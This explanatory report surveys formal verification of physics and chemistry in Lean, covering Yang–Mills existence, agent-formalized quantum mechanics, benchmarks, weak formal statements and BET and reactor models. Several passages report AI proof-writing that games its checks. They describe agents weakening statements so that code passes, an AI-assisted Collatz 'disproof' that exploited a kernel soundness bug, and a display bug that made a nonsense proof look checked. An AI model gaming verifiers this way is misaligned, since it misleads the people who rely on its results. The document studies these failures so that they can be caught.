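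The first release assumed three results as axioms: Minlos' theorem, the nuclearity of the space of test functions, and Goursat's theorem (a function with a complex derivative has a convergent power series). Later releases included proofs of the first two and a different proof of OS0 that didn't need the third, so the result now depends only on Lean's standard logical axioms. Matteo Cipollina independently produced another version without extra axioms.

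Several definitions were wrong at first, including early versions of the OS axioms. The most instructive mistake was in the covariance, which they had first defined as physicists do, as an integral of waves weighted by 1/(k₀² + p² + m²). Ron Nissim, a mathematician who joined later, noticed that this integral does not converge absolutely. Mathlib sets such integrals to zero. A covariance of zero would make the field zero everywhere, and the zero field satisfies the axioms. The formula with the Bessel function avoids the problem, and they began to check systematically that their integrals converged absolutely.

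Mathlib's coverage determined the overall approach. The Wightman axioms are closer to how physicists define a quantum theory, but they need more theory of operators on infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces than Mathlib has. The Glimm–Jaffe axioms turn the problem into one about probability measures, which Mathlib covers relatively well. Douglas and colleagues also used rapidly decaying test functions, which Mathlib already had, instead of the ones in Glimm and Jaffe's book, which vanish outside a bounded region. Elsewhere they used two conventions for the Fourier transform that differ by a factor of 2π. These are easy to confuse on paper, but Lean rejects a proof that mixes them up.

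Lean has not yet checked the step from the five axioms to a quantum theory. This step is the reconstruction theorem, which Osterwalder and Schrader published in 1973 and to which they had to add a growth condition in 1975. It is still not completely clear which version of the axioms is both provable and exactly strong enough for the theorem. Douglas and Xi Yin are studying how to formalize it.

### Particles that affect one another

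In the free theory, the covariance C determines the average of any product of fields. By Wick's theorem, that average is a sum over the ways to pair the fields, with one factor of C for each pair. The particles therefore do not interact, even when they meet, so nothing in nature could detect them.

The simplest interaction adds a multiple of φ⁴ to S. But φ has no value at a point, and the average of φ(x)⁴ is infinite, so the new term is meaningless until someone subtracts the infinities consistently. Mathematicians did this in two and three dimensions in the 1970s, and Douglas and colleagues think the two-dimensional proofs could be formalized. The construction fails in four dimensions, where Aizenman and Duminil-Copin proved in 2021 that the interaction disappears as the grid spacing shrinks, leaving only a free field. The Higgs field also has a φ⁴ term, though it has four components instead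 of one, and physicists expect that its interaction would also disappear if the field were isolated.

The best hope for an interacting theory in four dimensions was the type Yang and Mills wrote down in 1954, as 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) recounts. One such theory describes gluons, the carriers of the strong force that holds quarks together. Unlike light, gluons act directly on one another, so they form an interacting theory even without quarks. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof that, for every compact simple gauge group (the symmetry that defines a particular theory), a nontrivial quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions and has a mass gap.

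A mass gap means that every state other than the vacuum has at least some fixed positive energy. The free field has one because its particles have mass m by assumption, and its covariance falls off with distance r roughly as e^(−mr). With m = 0, the covariance would be 1/(4π²r²), which at a distance of 10 is over 5,000 times larger than for m = 1. Experiments and computer simulations indicate that gluon fields also show the faster fall, although their classical equations contain no mass. This would explain why the strong force has a short range and why nobody sees a free gluon, but the gap still has to be derived from the theory.

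### Existence proved, the gap still open

In March 2026 Douglas and colleagues described even the theory's existence as unproved. OpenAI's models proved it that autumn. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and gave the proof to five physicists to check before publication. David Gross chaired the group, which included Douglas and Jaffe. Jaffe had written the official description of the prize problem with Edward Witten. The written proof had 1,147 pages, according to Lausson (2026) in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*. There was also a version in Lean.

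Lean could confirm the proof but not that the theorem was about Yang–Mills theory. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, call the formal theorem that OpenAI first offered "a bit too weak" to establish that connection. The free field, for example, satisfies all five axioms but is not the intended theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's construction passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

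The mass gap remains unproved. In a Russian explainer from 1 December, *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, Antipov (2026) still describes it as a puzzle worth a million dollars. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published three days later, discusses other prize problems that AI had recently helped to solve but does not discuss the mass gap. It also restates that a prize depends on both correctness and broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

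### What stands behind the Standard Model

Most predictions for particle colliders come from perturbation theory, which treats interactions as small corrections and adds them up in powers of a small number. Each term has a definite value once physicists subtract the infinities. But they generally expect the series to diverge, so it does not define the theory it is supposed to approximate.

Perturbation theory is of little use for calculating the proton's mass, which comes mainly from the motion and interactions of the quarks and gluons inside it. Physicists calculate it on a grid instead. At any fixed grid spacing and volume, the calculation is completely defined mathematically, and its results agree with experiment. The existence proof that the committee checked covers the limit of zero spacing, but only for gluons, and a proton also contains quarks.

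The weak force is harder to define even on a grid, because it treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. A derivative multiplies a wave by its wavenumber k. On a grid of spacing a, the natural substitute multiplies it by sin(ka)/a, which is correctly zero at k = 0 but is also zero at k = π/a. The second zero behaves like an extra particle with the opposite handedness. The overlap fermion method removes the extra particle but leaves a phase to be chosen. According to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026), how to choose it had been an open problem for the full Standard Model for more than 25 years. In October 2026 the physicist Nathaniel Craig proposed a solution, which OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice* presents as a candidate definition. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the detailed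 proof.

OpenAI has also announced what it calls completions of the Standard Model. The committee released them in November without assessing them. In a post on a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the objection that one of these constructions has no Higgs field and no symmetry breaking, so it is not about the Standard Model. If that is right, the construction has a larger version of the problem the committee had with the first theorem.

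As of December 2026, no prediction about real, interacting particles is based on an assessed construction of the complete continuum theory. This is less of an obstacle for practical models than it sounds, because a fine enough grid gives well-defined answers and modelling a machine doesn't require the grid spacing to be zero.

### Physics ahead of its foundations

Lean proofs require rigorous definitions, so Douglas and colleagues chose a field that mathematicians had understood since the 1970s. They are not convinced that formalization must always require such definitions, and ask whether it could rest on foundations closer to ordinary physical reasoning.

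Douglas and colleagues also defend informal reasoning in its own right. Physicists often understand more than they can prove, and making an idea precise too early can hinder its development. They borrow an argument from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. A mature formalism helps a community solve problems, but it also encourages people to treat an anomaly as a technical puzzle when it may be a sign that the concepts are wrong. Informal arguments make it quicker to try out alternatives. Yang–Mills theory supports their case, since it went 72 years without an existence proof and physicists built the Standard Model on it long before the proof was found.

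They compromise by writing down axioms that capture what physicists currently believe about a theory, then using a proof assistant to find out what follows. Douglas did this for Seiberg–Witten theory. Physicists would then work from the top down, measuring progress by how many assumptions they have made explicit and how many of those they have since proved, whereas mathematicians can count the theorems they have built up from the foundations.

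Much of the everyday work needs no new foundations. Long algebraic calculations are already rigorous, but Douglas and colleagues found them surprisingly hard to carry out in Lean and would rather connect Lean to computer algebra systems. Lean would then check that the definitions and conventions on either side of a calculation match. They think such a check might have caught a wrong sign convention that caused a long-standing disagreement between theory and experiment over the magnetism of the muon, a particle similar to the electron but heavier.

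Even so, they expect rigour to prevail in the long run, as it has in statistics and computer science, at least for large theories developed over decades. They compare formalization to compiling a program, which takes more work at the start but catches many errors before the program runs. Quantum gravity is not ready to be formalized. Its path integral is supposed to run over all possible geometries of spacetime, and physicists do not yet know how to define the measure or even exactly which geometries to include.

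## AI-written formal physics and the errors a checker cannot see

In Douglas and Hoback's work on quantum field theory, AI agents wrote most of the proofs but not the basic definitions. *Autonomous formalisation of finite-dimensional quantum mechanics grounded in axiomatic foundations* (Koppens, 2026) presents a system whose agents also write the definitions and statements. The agents worked through Nielsen and Chuang's *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*, the field's standard textbook, and no person intervened in the content of any item. The kernel still checked every proof, but it could not check whether a formal statement means the same as the sentence in the book.

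### A textbook formalized by agents

The system starts from the book's text, a mathematical foundation and the postulates of quantum mechanics. Its agents plan the library and write, review and repair the Lean code. They coordinate through knowledge graphs, networks of linked facts that change as the work proceeds.

Similar systems for mathematics show why this division of labour is useful. A textbook's later results depend on its earlier ones, so Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, schedule thousands of agents according to those dependencies. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes RepoProver, in which some agents write statements with placeholder proofs and others fill in the proofs. Separate reviewers compare the statements with the source and judge the quality of the code. Someone else has to check the statement because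 an agent that only has to get its code past the kernel can succeed by making the statement easier.

The physical premises of the library are the four postulates that Nielsen and Chuang state:

- The state of an isolated system is a unit vector ψ in a complex Hilbert space.
- The state changes over time by a unitary operator.
- A measurement is a set of operators Mₘ, one for each outcome m, with Σ Mₘ†Mₘ = I. Outcome m has probability ‖Mₘψ‖².
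- The state space of a combined system is the tensor product of the state spaces of its parts.

That the numbers ‖Mₘψ‖² add up to 1 follows from linear algebra alone, because their sum is ψ†(Σ Mₘ†Mₘ)ψ = ψ†ψ. Interpreting them as the probabilities of laboratory results requires a postulate. Koppens's library formally separates the postulates from the mathematics by keeping them in their own layer, and Koppens knows of no earlier physics library that enforces this separation. A reader who doubts a postulate should then be able to see which results depend on it.

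The agents formalized 505 of the 509 items in scope and corrected 24 errors in a book that students have used for about 25 years. Yin, Koppens and colleagues extracted 687 numbered items from the book, but excluded essay prompts, graph plotting, intuitive arguments, numerical calculations, research problems and anything about infinite-dimensional systems. The 505 items are therefore 99 per cent of those in scope but 74 per cent of the total. The same library later served as the basis for formalizing three research papers and 28 landmark theorems from outside the book. These are a harder test of its definitions than the book is, because nobody had planned the library around them.

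### A benchmark from the same book

In September 2026 Yin and colleagues released AxQM, a benchmark of 1,019 tasks for AI systems that write proofs. Each task is a Lean statement with its proof missing. The tasks cover 479 of the formalized items, some of which need several tasks to capture their full meaning. The benchmark leaves out the other 26 items, some because they duplicate another item or are already in Mathlib. To pass, a proof must compile without `sorry` and without new axioms. Yin and colleagues have a proof of every task, so each is solvable, and they keep the proofs private so that models cannot train on them.

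Some tasks are one-line identities about 2 × 2 matrices. The longest known proof needed more than 450 new definitions and lemmas. Difficulty in Lean can also differ from difficulty on paper, as in the exercise whose hint invokes Schauder's fixed-point theorem, which Mathlib lacks. The exercise is to show that every quantum channel E leaves some state unchanged. The replacement proof starts from any state σ, applies the channel again and again, and averages the first n states:

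Aₙ = (σ + E(σ) + … + Eⁿ⁻¹(σ)) / n.

Channels are linear, so applying E to this average moves every term along by one, and only the ends differ:

E(Aₙ) − Aₙ = (Eⁿ(σ) − σ) / n.

The difference shrinks to zero as n grows. Because the set of density matrices is compact, the averages come arbitrarily close to some state, and E leaves that state unchanged. For example, a channel that always flips a qubit sends 0 to 1 and back forever, but the averages approach an even mixture of 0 and 1, which the flip does not change. This argument is more elementary than the one the book suggests.

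AxQM is about four times the size of the next largest benchmark for writing physics proofs in Lean. Yin and colleagues published it without scores for any model. It had more human input than the phrase "fully autonomous" in Koppens's abstract suggests, since Yin produced the underlying library and Taylor compared the formal statements with the book.

### Checked statements that miss the physics

Code can compile, contain no `sorry`, add no axioms and still leave out the physics. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with the elementary exercise of showing that a particle starting from rest with constant acceleration travels a distance quadratic in time.

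```
def distanceTraveled (a t : ℝ) : ℝ := a * t ^ 2 / 2

theorem distanceTraveled_eq (a t : ℝ) :
    distanceTraveled a t = a * t ^ 2 / 2 := rfl
```

The first line defines the distance as the answer to the exercise, and the theorem then shows that the answer equals itself. `rfl` proves any equation whose two sides are the same by definition, so it would also prove the theorem with at³/7 in both places. Each line looks reasonable on its own, so the mistake is easy to miss in a long file.

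A faithful version has to introduce the particle's motion as an unknown function and derive the formula from the conditions on it. In Lean one could write:

```
theorem position_eq (a : ℝ) (x v : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hx : ∀ t, HasDerivAt x (v t) t)
    (hv : ∀ t, HasDerivAt v a t)
    (x0 : x 0 = 0) (v0 : v 0 = 0) (t : ℝ) :
    x t = a * t ^ 2 / 2
```

The hypotheses are that the position x has derivative v, the velocity v has derivative a, and x and v are both zero at time zero. Proving the theorem now requires integrating the equation of motion, which was the point of the exercise.

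Leaving out v and writing the acceleration with Mathlib's function `deriv` would make the theorem shorter but false, because `deriv` returns zero wherever a function has no derivative. For example, a particle could follow ½at² up to time zero, then jump forward five metres and follow ½at² + 5. It has no velocity at the moment of the jump, so `deriv` returns zero there, which is the velocity the exercise prescribes. The particle therefore satisfies all the conditions, but its position is wrong at every later time. The kernel would at least reject any attempted proof of the shorter theorem.

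The order of quantifiers can also empty a statement of content. To simulate a quantum system whose energy has two parts, A and B, a computer can alternate short steps of each. With m steps, the error f(m) should be at most K/m for some constant K. If A and B are the qubit operators X and Z, for instance, and the total time is 1, the error is about 0.07 with ten steps and 0.007 with a hundred, and K = 1 is enough for every m. The claim has the form

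∃ K, ∀ m, f(m) ≤ K/m.

Yin and colleagues found a benchmark task that instead has the form

∀ m, ∃ K, f(m) ≤ K/m.

Here K may depend on m, so one can choose K = m·f(m), and the inequality becomes f(m) ≤ f(m). A useless method whose error stayed at 0.5 would also satisfy the inequality, with K = 5 for ten steps and K = 50 for a hundred. The 2006 paper on Higgs stability confused the same two orders of quantifiers. Formalizing the paper in Lean exposed the confusion because the published theorem claimed the stronger statement. In the benchmark, the formal statement is the weaker one, so it has a valid proof and the checker reports no error.

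The same collection contains the weak theorem about phase estimation, which assumes what it should prove. Suppose a gate U multiplies a state u by e^(2πiφ). Phase estimation uses an extra register that can hold the numbers from 0 to N − 1. If Nφ is a whole number, the register ends up holding Nφ. For example, with N = 8 and φ = 3/8, it ends up holding 3.

To prove this, one has to follow the circuit. It puts the register into an equal superposition of all N numbers k, multiplies the term for each k by e^(2πikφ), and applies an inverse Fourier transform. The amplitude for reading j is then

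(1/N) Σₖ e^(2πik(φ − j/N)).

When j = Nφ, every term in the sum is 1, so the amplitude is 1. For any other j, the terms are spread evenly around a circle and cancel.

The task asks for the result when the input is a superposition of two such states, αu₁ + βu₂. The formal statement assumes that the procedure gives the right answer for each such state on its own, rather than deriving this from the circuit, so the answer for a superposition follows by linearity in one step. The theorem holds for any linear map with this behaviour, whether or not a quantum computer could carry it out. Yin and colleagues publish a competing benchmark, so they had a reason to look for faults in this one, but anyone can confirm both faults by reading the statements.

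A translation can also get the types wrong. *FormalScience* (Meadows, Zhang and Freitas, 2026) used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 to formalize 200 university physics problems. One physicist supervised the work for up to a month, and the total cost was about $50. All 200 compile, but about half involve vector calculus or quantum operators in Dirac's notation, which Lean does not support directly, so the models had to find substitutes. According to an AI judge, only 72 per cent of the formal statements preserved the logic of the original, the lowest figure among the seven collections compared. The paper names the ways in which meaning drifts, such as "notational collapse".

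An ordinary number is the most tempting substitute for a quantum operator, because the formulas then look the same as in the textbook. For numbers, Lean's `ring` tactic proves that (x + z)² = x² + 2xz + z². But the Pauli operators X and Z satisfy XZ = −ZX, so the middle terms cancel and (X + Z)² is twice the identity. The formula Lean proved is therefore correct for numbers but false for these operators.

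Position Q and momentum P cause a worse problem, because textbooks assume that QP − PQ = iħ. If Q and P are numbers, the left side is zero, which contradicts the fact that ħ is positive. A theorem with this hypothesis is vacuous. One could use it to prove that the lowest energy of an oscillator is ½ħω, which is right, or 7ħω, which is wrong. Finite matrices cannot satisfy the relation either, because QP and PQ have the same trace. The left side therefore has trace zero, whereas iħ times the n × n identity has trace iħn. The relation needs an infinite-dimensional space, which the Nielsen and Chuang library does not cover.

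### What the 2025 benchmark measured

LeanPhysBench, the test set introduced by *Lean4Physics*, predates all this work. It has 200 problems, 104 from college textbooks and 96 from competitions, and half of them are about mechanics. One expert formalized each problem and at least two others checked it. The accompanying library, the one confusingly named PhysLib, extends Tao's system of units and adds physical laws. Each model had 16 attempts at every problem, both with and without this library:

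| Model | With the library | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.5% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 2.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures.) The scores are out of date. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and AI agents have since proved nearly everything in scope in a graduate textbook. The library's large effect still suggests that the general models failed partly because they lacked suitable definitions and lemmas. But even with the library, Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o solved none of the 34 hardest problems.

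It is less clear how much physics the problems test. To write a formal statement, the researchers had a language model solve the problem step by step, then took the relevant laws and conditions from its solution. In one published example, the position of a body is 3t² − 2t metres after t seconds, and the task is to find its acceleration a and initial velocity v₀. The formal statement includes the general formula ½at² + v₀t as a hypothesis, which a physics student could fairly start from too. Comparing the two expressions at one and two seconds gives ½a + v₀ = 1 and 2a + 2v₀ = 8, so a = 6 and v₀ = −2, without any calculus.

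The other example, about a body moving in a circle with friction, gives away more of the solution. Its hypotheses include the equations for the balance of horizontal and vertical forces, as well as the formulas for the friction and the normal force (the push of the surface) that come from solving those equations. These formulas follow from the other hypotheses, so they don't weaken the theorem, but the model no longer has to derive them.

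### Review by people and by models

The most direct remedy is for someone who understands both the physics and Lean to read the formal statements. When *MerLean* (Li, 2026) announced an AI system that formalizes quantum computing papers, a reader on the Lean forum asked whether anyone who knew both subjects had reviewed it. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) tells mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if they leave all the writing to AI.

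Reviewers can skip the proofs, which saves a lot of work. The AxQM library has 10,560 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like), but the tasks need only 3,519 of them to compile. But the definitions a short statement depends on can be long. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, with no proof, took over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Physics starts with fewer ready-made definitions than mathematics, so the problem is likely to be worse there.

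AI reviewers can read that much code. Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026, has an AI model assess whether each formal statement fairly represents the informal one, though it states in its policy that this is not expert review. Such assessments can be unreliable. In *FormalScience*, one AI judge found that 76.5 per cent of GPT-5.1's first attempts at the 200 problems preserved the logic of the original, while another put the figure for the same translations at 28 per cent. Both ranked GPT-5.1 above the other models they compared, so they could be useful for choosing between translations even if neither percentage is reliable. Both judges were small models, and stronger ones should do better, but a reviewer that uses the same model as the writer may misread the original in the same way.

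Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, so no algorithm can do it for every text. This is a worst-case result. People routinely prove that particular programs halt, although no algorithm can decide this for every program, and a reviewer may likewise be able to settle what one exercise in Nielsen and Chuang means. The theorem is still a reason to doubt any promise of a translator that never needs checking.

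### Lemmas and reuse

Tests like the one for the kinetic-energy formula are called characterizing lemmas, and Krippendorf and colleagues report that many physics projects require them before accepting a definition. For `distanceTraveled`, the obvious lemmas are that its second derivative in time is `a`, and that the distance and velocity are zero at the start. The definition alone proves nothing, but proving these lemmas would show that the formula describes one possible motion. The exercise also requires showing that it is the only one, which these lemmas would not do.

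Characterizing lemmas help less when the definitions are right but the theorem is too weak. In that case, it helps to try proving a false statement of the same form. In the simulation task, a reviewer could replace 1/m with 1/m². The method's error does not generally shrink that fast, but setting K = m²·f(m) proves the new statement as easily as setting K = m·f(m) proved the original. This shows that the original statement did not constrain how fast the error shrinks.

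Reuse provides many such checks without anyone planning them. The median AxQM item shares 84 per cent of the declarations it depends on with at least one other item. The most heavily used of the Pauli matrices X, Y and Z supports 159 items. If Y had the wrong sign, Y² would still be the identity and YZ would still equal −ZY, but XY would be −iZ instead of iZ. With so many items depending on Y, some proof would probably break.

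Yin and colleagues do not treat the 84 per cent as a guarantee. An item can depend on a definition without using the part that is wrong. Reuse is also least useful for finding errors in an item's own formal statement, because there may be nothing built on it. The simulation and phase-estimation tasks went wrong in their formal statements.

Tau Ceti, a library that AI agents write on top of Mathlib, has made this approach its policy. According to *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, the library treats definitions formalized by AI as untrusted until adversarial review and later results support them. It contains a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. An AI system from the company Axiom has proved the statement. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs Xena, had met nobody who claimed to have checked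 the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. This is reasonable, because the theorem lists every finite simple group, so a mistake in defining one of them would probably make the theorem false.

Few theorems in physics are that demanding. Most are conditional, and a conditional theorem can easily stay true when a definition in it is wrong. The theorem about kinetic energy, for example, still holds if the definition omits the factor of one half. A successful proof is therefore weaker evidence that the definitions are correct in a physics library than in Tau Ceti.

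### Buzzard's questions and the kernel bug

Buzzard proposes four questions to ask before believing that AI-written Lean code establishes a result: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel accepts it.

The first of these already causes trouble with research papers. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that the code did, but a reader who sees Lean code beside a paper could easily assume so. In the code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, the main theorem is one of the paper's corollaries.

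Compiling the code can also be a serious obstacle. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Several tools now automate parts of these checks. Hatfield (2026) described a home-made system that searched proofs for 19 forbidden words and inspected their axioms. In response, Johan Commelin, a Lean mathematician, pointed to Comparator as the recommended way to verify AI-generated proofs. It compares a submitted theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, so an AI system cannot prove a different statement unnoticed. A person still has to write or approve the trusted copy.

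In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean and its main independent checker, nanoda, both accepted it. The proof was wrong and exploited a soundness bug, a mistake that lets a kernel accept a proof of a false statement. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel dropped certain parameters without checking them when it processed one type nested inside another. An ill-formed expression hidden in those parameters could be used to prove anything. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because an earlier stage of Lean catches such expressions, but the "disproof" bypassed that stage by sending its definitions straight to the kernel. De Moura's team had a fix ready an hour after receiving a minimal example.

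Nanoda missed the false proof because of an unrelated bug. Its developers had fixed the bug a week earlier, but Kumar had used an older version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) argues that Lean's kernel has to contain so much because Lean stores each proof as an object for other programs to recheck. Isabelle doesn't need stored proofs, because only a small protected part of the program can create theorems. Paulson knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an unsound proof that had got past a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura replies that the second checker still made cheating harder, because the false proof needed a different bug in each of the two programs. Both points are fair. Rechecking reduces the risk, but by less than it would if the programs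 failed independently, since the same powerful AI models can search for bugs in all of them.

Lean's developers have since proved a kernel correct. Claude wrote the new kernel, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent, under Joachim Breitner's supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. According to de Moura, con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes mathematicians turning to it in November as they rushed to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

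Some faults lie outside the kernel. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used a bug in how Lean slices text to make a nonsensical few-line proof appear on screen as if it had been checked. A reader who relies on the display is trusting much more software than the kernel alone.

For code that nobody wrote to deceive, asking Buzzard's question about the statement seems to reveal more problems than asking his question about the kernel. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, applied all four questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's pages. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems now listed an extra standard axiom, although their meaning had not changed. Thirteen of the site's statements had gone beyond what the files prove.

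## Formal models of reactors, materials and electronic circuits

Chemists and engineers often use models whose assumptions fit on one page, so a reader can compare the formal version with the original in minutes. This is rarely possible in quantum field theory. Tyler Josephson's group, which built the Lean library with dimensions in its types, has formalized several of these models. *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues, 2022) starts with two theories of how gas molecules stick to a solid surface.

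### Gas on a surface

Langmuir's theory from 1918 assumes that the surface has a fixed number of equivalent sites, each of which can hold one molecule. Molecules land at a rate proportional to the pressure P and to the concentration S of empty sites. They leave at a rate proportional to the concentration A of occupied sites. At equilibrium the two rates are equal:

k_ad P S = k_d A.

Dividing both sides by k_d S gives A/S = KP, where K = k_ad/k_d. The occupied fraction of the surface is θ = A/(S + A), and dividing top and bottom by S gives Langmuir's law:

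θ = KP/(1 + KP).

If K is 2 per bar and the pressure is 1.5 bar, then KP = 3 and three quarters of the sites are occupied. When Bobbin and colleagues first submitted their paper, one equation had S in place of the total S + A, which would have given 3 instead of ¾ with these numbers. The mistake was in the written derivation, not the Lean code. The reviewers missed it, but a reader of the preprint found it.

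The Lean proof needs two conditions that the written derivation leaves out, S ≠ 0 and k_d ≠ 0. The first excludes a surface with no sites. If S were zero, nothing could land, so at equilibrium nothing could leave either, and A would also be zero. If k_d were zero, molecules would never leave, so at zero pressure the surface could stay three quarters full forever. The formula would still give zero, because Lean sets K = k_ad/0 to zero.

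These conditions are enough for the algebra but weaker than the physics requires. For example, k_ad = −2, k_d = 1, P = 1, S = 1 and A = −2 satisfy every hypothesis, and the theorem correctly gives θ = 2, or two molecules per site. Bobbin and colleagues note that one could instead require positive rate constants and concentrations.

Brunauer, Emmett and Teller extended the theory in 1938 to molecules that pile up in layers. In their model, which chemists call BET, the area covered by i layers is Cxⁱs₀. Here s₀ is the bare area, x is proportional to the pressure, and C compares how strongly the surface holds the first layer with how strongly later layers hold together. Summing over all i gives the average number of layers:

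Cx / ((1 − x)(1 − x + Cx)).

With C = 100 and x = 1/11, the BET formula gives exactly one layer. The sums converge only if x lies between 0 and 1, and at x = 2 the formula gives about minus one layer. Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeanBET* that the 1938 derivation omits this condition on x.

Brunauer and his co-authors originally argued that x is the pressure divided by the saturation pressure, at which the gas condenses, because the amount adsorbed becomes infinite both at saturation and at x = 1. Bobbin and colleagues found that this argument works only if C is at least 1, since otherwise the formula becomes infinite at a second positive pressure. They could not complete the argument in Lean with the mathematics then in Mathlib, so they assumed without proof that x equals this ratio.

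Lean exposed these gaps because the proofs depended on them. It could not detect a mistake in the same paper's section on thermodynamics, which defines an adiabatic system as one with constant energy. Physicists mean a system that exchanges no heat with its surroundings. Air squeezed quickly in a bicycle pump gains energy from the work done on it, even if no heat enters. Lean still accepted the proof of Boyle's law because the proof doesn't use this definition.

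### A program that measures surface area

Laboratories use BET theory to measure the surface area of porous materials. They record how much gas a sample takes up at a series of pressures, fit the BET formula to part of the data, and calculate the amount of gas that would form a single layer. The result depends heavily on which part they fit. When 61 laboratories analysed the same measurements, the highest area for some materials was more than five times the lowest. A Python program called BETSI removes this choice by trying every run of consecutive data points and applying fixed rules. Ugwuanyi and colleagues rewrote the procedure in Lean and proved theorems about it.

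Let p be the pressure as a fraction of the saturation pressure, n the amount of gas adsorbed and n_m the amount in a single layer. The BET formula then becomes a straight line in p:

p / (n(1 − p)) = 1/(n_m C) + p(C − 1)/(n_m C).

If the fitted line has intercept 0.001 and slope 0.099, then n_m is 1/(0.001 + 0.099) = 10 and C is 1 + 0.099/0.001 = 100. The program fits such a line to every window of consecutive points, so 40 points give 780 windows. It discards windows that fail certain checks, for example if C is negative or n(1 − p) decreases somewhere. From the rest, it keeps those that extend to the highest pressure, then picks the one with the smallest error.

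The main theorems about the program are:

- The transformed data lie exactly on this line if they obey the BET formula, which itself follows from the layer model.
- The program tries every window of at least two consecutive points and nothing else.
- When the fitting routine returns a line, no other line has a smaller sum of squared errors.
- Every window that passes the checks meets the formal criteria, and the selected result has the smallest error among those that extend to the highest pressure.

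The second theorem illustrates what proof adds to testing, because tests can find a missing window but cannot establish that no window will be missing for any data set.

These theorems are about real numbers, but the program calculates with floating-point numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. Ugwuanyi and colleagues wrote each function once for an unspecified type of number, then used the real version for proofs and the floating-point version for calculation. The two versions have the same structure, but no theorem bounds the difference between their results.

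Exact and floating-point arithmetic can disagree about whether a window passes. Suppose two successive measurements are p = 0.5 with n = 0.2, and p = 0.9 with n = 1. In exact arithmetic, n(1 − p) is 0.1 both times, so it has not decreased and the check passes. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 1 − 0.9 gives 0.09999999999999998, so the check fails and the program discards the window. Ugwuanyi and colleagues argue that measurements rarely fall so close to a threshold and that experimental noise is far larger than rounding errors. Their argument is reasonable for most data, but it concerns typical measurements and does not prove anything about the program.

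The theorem about the checks guarantees that every accepted window is valid, but it does not rule out rejecting valid windows, so even a program that rejected every window would satisfy it.

The theorems did not cover some choices, such as how to interpolate between data points. BETSI uses a smooth curve, whereas the first Lean version used straight lines. This violated none of the specifications, and only a comparison with BETSI's results revealed the difference. After the correction, the two programs agreed to machine precision on 18 of 19 sets of measurements. On the last, for a material called UiO-66, they differ by 0.03 per cent. This is too large for a rounding error but much smaller than typical experimental uncertainty, and Ugwuanyi and colleagues have not found the cause.

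### Concentrations in a reactor

The contents of a chemical reactor change, and engineers usually simulate them for one set of starting conditions at a time. *Formal verification of isothermal chemical reactors* (Feyzishendi, Hamer and colleagues, 2025) instead proves limits that hold for whole families of conditions. The proofs use KeYmaera X, a theorem prover with a kernel of about 1,700 lines, designed for systems that change continuously.

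Their simplest case is a closed tank, or batch reactor, in which substance A turns into substance B at a constant temperature. The concentrations obey

A′ = −kA, B′ = kA,

where the prime means rate of change. The claim is that B never exceeds A₀ + B₀, the total at the start. KeYmaera X could not prove this on its own in a reasonable time, so Feyzishendi and colleagues supplied two intermediate facts.

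First, A + B never changes, because its rate of change is −kA + kA = 0. Conservation of matter is thus derived from the equations rather than assumed. Second, A stays positive. KeYmaera X cannot work directly with the exponential in the solution A₀e^(−kt), so Feyzishendi and colleagues add an auxiliary variable y, with y′ = ½ky and a starting value that makes Ay² = 1. The rate of change of Ay² is −kAy² + kAy² = 0, so Ay² is always 1, and A = 1/y² is always positive. Since A + B is constant and A is positive, B must be below A₀ + B₀.

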